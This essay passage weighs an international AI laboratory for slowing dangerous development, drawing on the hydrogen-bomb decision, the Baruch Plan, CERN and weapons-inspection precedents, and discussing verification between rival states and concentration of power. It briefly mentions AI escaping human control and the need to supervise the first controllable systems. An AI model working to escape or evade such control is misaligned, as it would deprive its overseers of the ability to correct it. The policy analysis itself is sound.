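In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet nuclear test, the American Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it, and several hoped that American restraint would set an example. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Edward Teller, who thought Los Alamos was too slow, campaigned for a second weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore in 1952. In 1954 the government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because of his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

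The scientists had all the expertise an AI laboratory could need, and they recommended restraint when their government had the most to lose by it. They could not enforce this advice, because the government owned the project. When the government became dissatisfied with one laboratory, it built another. MAGIC's scientists would be in a similar position if a powerful member state decided that another country was cheating. A treaty could give the scientists a formal veto, but that state would still have its own chips and engineers.

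Politics can also divide an international laboratory that has no military purpose. In November 2024, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia over the war in Ukraine, a decision that affected about 500 scientists. Swissinfo reports fears that Switzerland, which hosts CERN, could be excluded from a European "CERN for AI" for geopolitical reasons. A government that withdrew its experts from an AI laboratory would get back people who knew how to build the laboratory's most dangerous systems, whereas physicists who lose access to CERN cannot build a particle accelerator at home.

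### Approval to proceed between rival states

Any institution that plans to eventually build powerful AI needs a way to decide whether the next step is safe enough. Carlsmith warns that when rival states are involved, the inspectors who judge this could leak each side's methods to the other, even if both sides sincerely want to cooperate.

If the United States suspects that China has a hidden AI project, it will expect every safety case it shows to international inspectors to help that project. The country in the lead has the most to lose, because an agreement that required it to share its methods would remove much of the advantage that a freeze would preserve.

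One reply is to stop keeping the research secret. In the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, several companies in several countries would advance slowly and publish nearly everything. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists what they would disclose about their frontier data centres, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint American and Chinese regulatory system the plan's linchpin.

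Sharing research gives away less if the secrets are already leaking. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast interview that security experts at major AI companies assume China has probably penetrated them and could take what it wanted. Carlsmith agrees that sharing would then change little, but he expects national security officials to resist it anyway. Publication would also help every illegal project in the world, because these projects would no longer have to discover better methods themselves. Limits on chips would then be almost the only thing holding them back.

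Another reply is to let inspectors check a fact without seeing the secret behind it. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to do this for plutonium from dismantled weapons. A detector measured the contents of a sealed container, and a screen showed inspectors only whether the contents passed each test, such as containing more than an agreed mass of plutonium. The equipment worked in demonstrations, but the three parties never put it into use.

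Carlsmith hopes that AI could help with this kind of verification. An AI system might read a secret safety case, report whether it met the standard, and then delete what it had read. But both sides would have to trust the AI and agree beforehand on what it should look for. Nobody can yet define what counts as an adequate argument that a superhuman system is safe, whereas physicists could define a mass of plutonium exactly.

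The remaining option is to postpone the question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances and keeping today's safe applications in use until development can proceed without the risks. Rivals would need to confirm only that the others had stopped. Carlsmith finds this simplicity attractive, but he thinks countries are less likely to sign an agreement with no serious plan for resuming development. A joint laboratory restricted to safety research would be a compromise, but its members would have to agree on which research was safe to do, and MAGIC's work on smaller models shows how difficult that could be.

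*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues) would allow the riskiest kind of AI development only inside a joint international laboratory. Rival experts would develop the methods together, so they would not need to inspect each other's secrets. However, this would put the most powerful technology in the world in one place.

### Concentration of power

A single international laboratory would both judge its AI and control it. Carlsmith considers this one of the main ways that trying to hold back AI could do more harm than good.

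Yudkowsky explains why the power might stay concentrated. The first AI that its operators could control would be fairly limited and need constant supervision. It could not defend anyone against an unrestricted superintelligence, so its operators would have to prevent everybody else from building one. They would find it simpler and safer to run any other advanced project on their own system than to supervise somebody else's. Every important use of such AI, including improving human intelligence, would then need their permission, and a bad decision by this one group could last for ever. A character in his fiction notices the same problem with the Keepers, who guard dangerous ideas in dath ilan. They usually get their way without explaining why, so if they were corrupt, they could be steering the whole civilisation.

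Countries would share this power unequally. Hausenloy and colleagues want every country to join the ban but, for security reasons, would let only selected experts work on the most advanced research. Most members would therefore give up their own AI projects and depend on promises from the few countries whose scientists took part.

Carlsmith suggests safeguards such as dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency, and setting a date on which the laboratory's powers expire. Independent bodies could help keep one another in check, as Bengio's laboratories are meant to, if each had its own funding and could block a decision alone. They would also slow decisions, which is mostly an advantage here.

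Expiry dates on an AI laboratory's powers are less reliable. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and members without nuclear weapons thereby lost their best chance to pressure those that had them. An AI laboratory's powers might become permanent in the same way. If the powers did expire, somebody would have to take charge of the laboratory's models and staff, most likely the country where they were located.

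Carlsmith points out that uncontrolled development also concentrates power, in a company or government that gets far enough ahead. A slower pace would give societies time to build checks on those who control AI. Even a government that does not believe AI could escape human control might therefore join, to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy.

Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid the problem by having no laboratory. They claim in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* that a ban would add little to state power. This is persuasive for a ban on large training runs, which governments can enforce by controlling conspicuous hardware, but much less so for one that also has to suppress research on algorithms for decades.

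### Which parts have a precedent

Governments came closest to creating an institution like MAGIC in 1946. An American committee proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June, adding a rule that no country could veto the punishment of violators. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaign for an international laboratory, takes the Baruch Plan as its model and describes it too generously as having nearly achieved its goals. Ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for it in December 1946, but the Soviet Union, which could veto it in the Security Council, abstained. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

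Most of the physical and practical parts of a sealed AI laboratory have precedents. Governments have built secret towns and kept experts in them for decades, though these towns still had spies and accidents. Rival states have let outsiders inspect dangerous material, and craftsmen have passed on difficult skills for more than a thousand years. The smallpox laboratories show that two rivals can accept a shared monopoly for forty years when neither has much use for the material it guards.

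There is no precedent for a lasting international monopoly on a technology that is both highly profitable and getting cheaper to copy. Rival states have never let a common body examine their most valuable secret research and decide whether it may continue. No laboratory has spent decades making a system more powerful while its owners held off using it until their own experts were satisfied. In October 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, and three months later President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.
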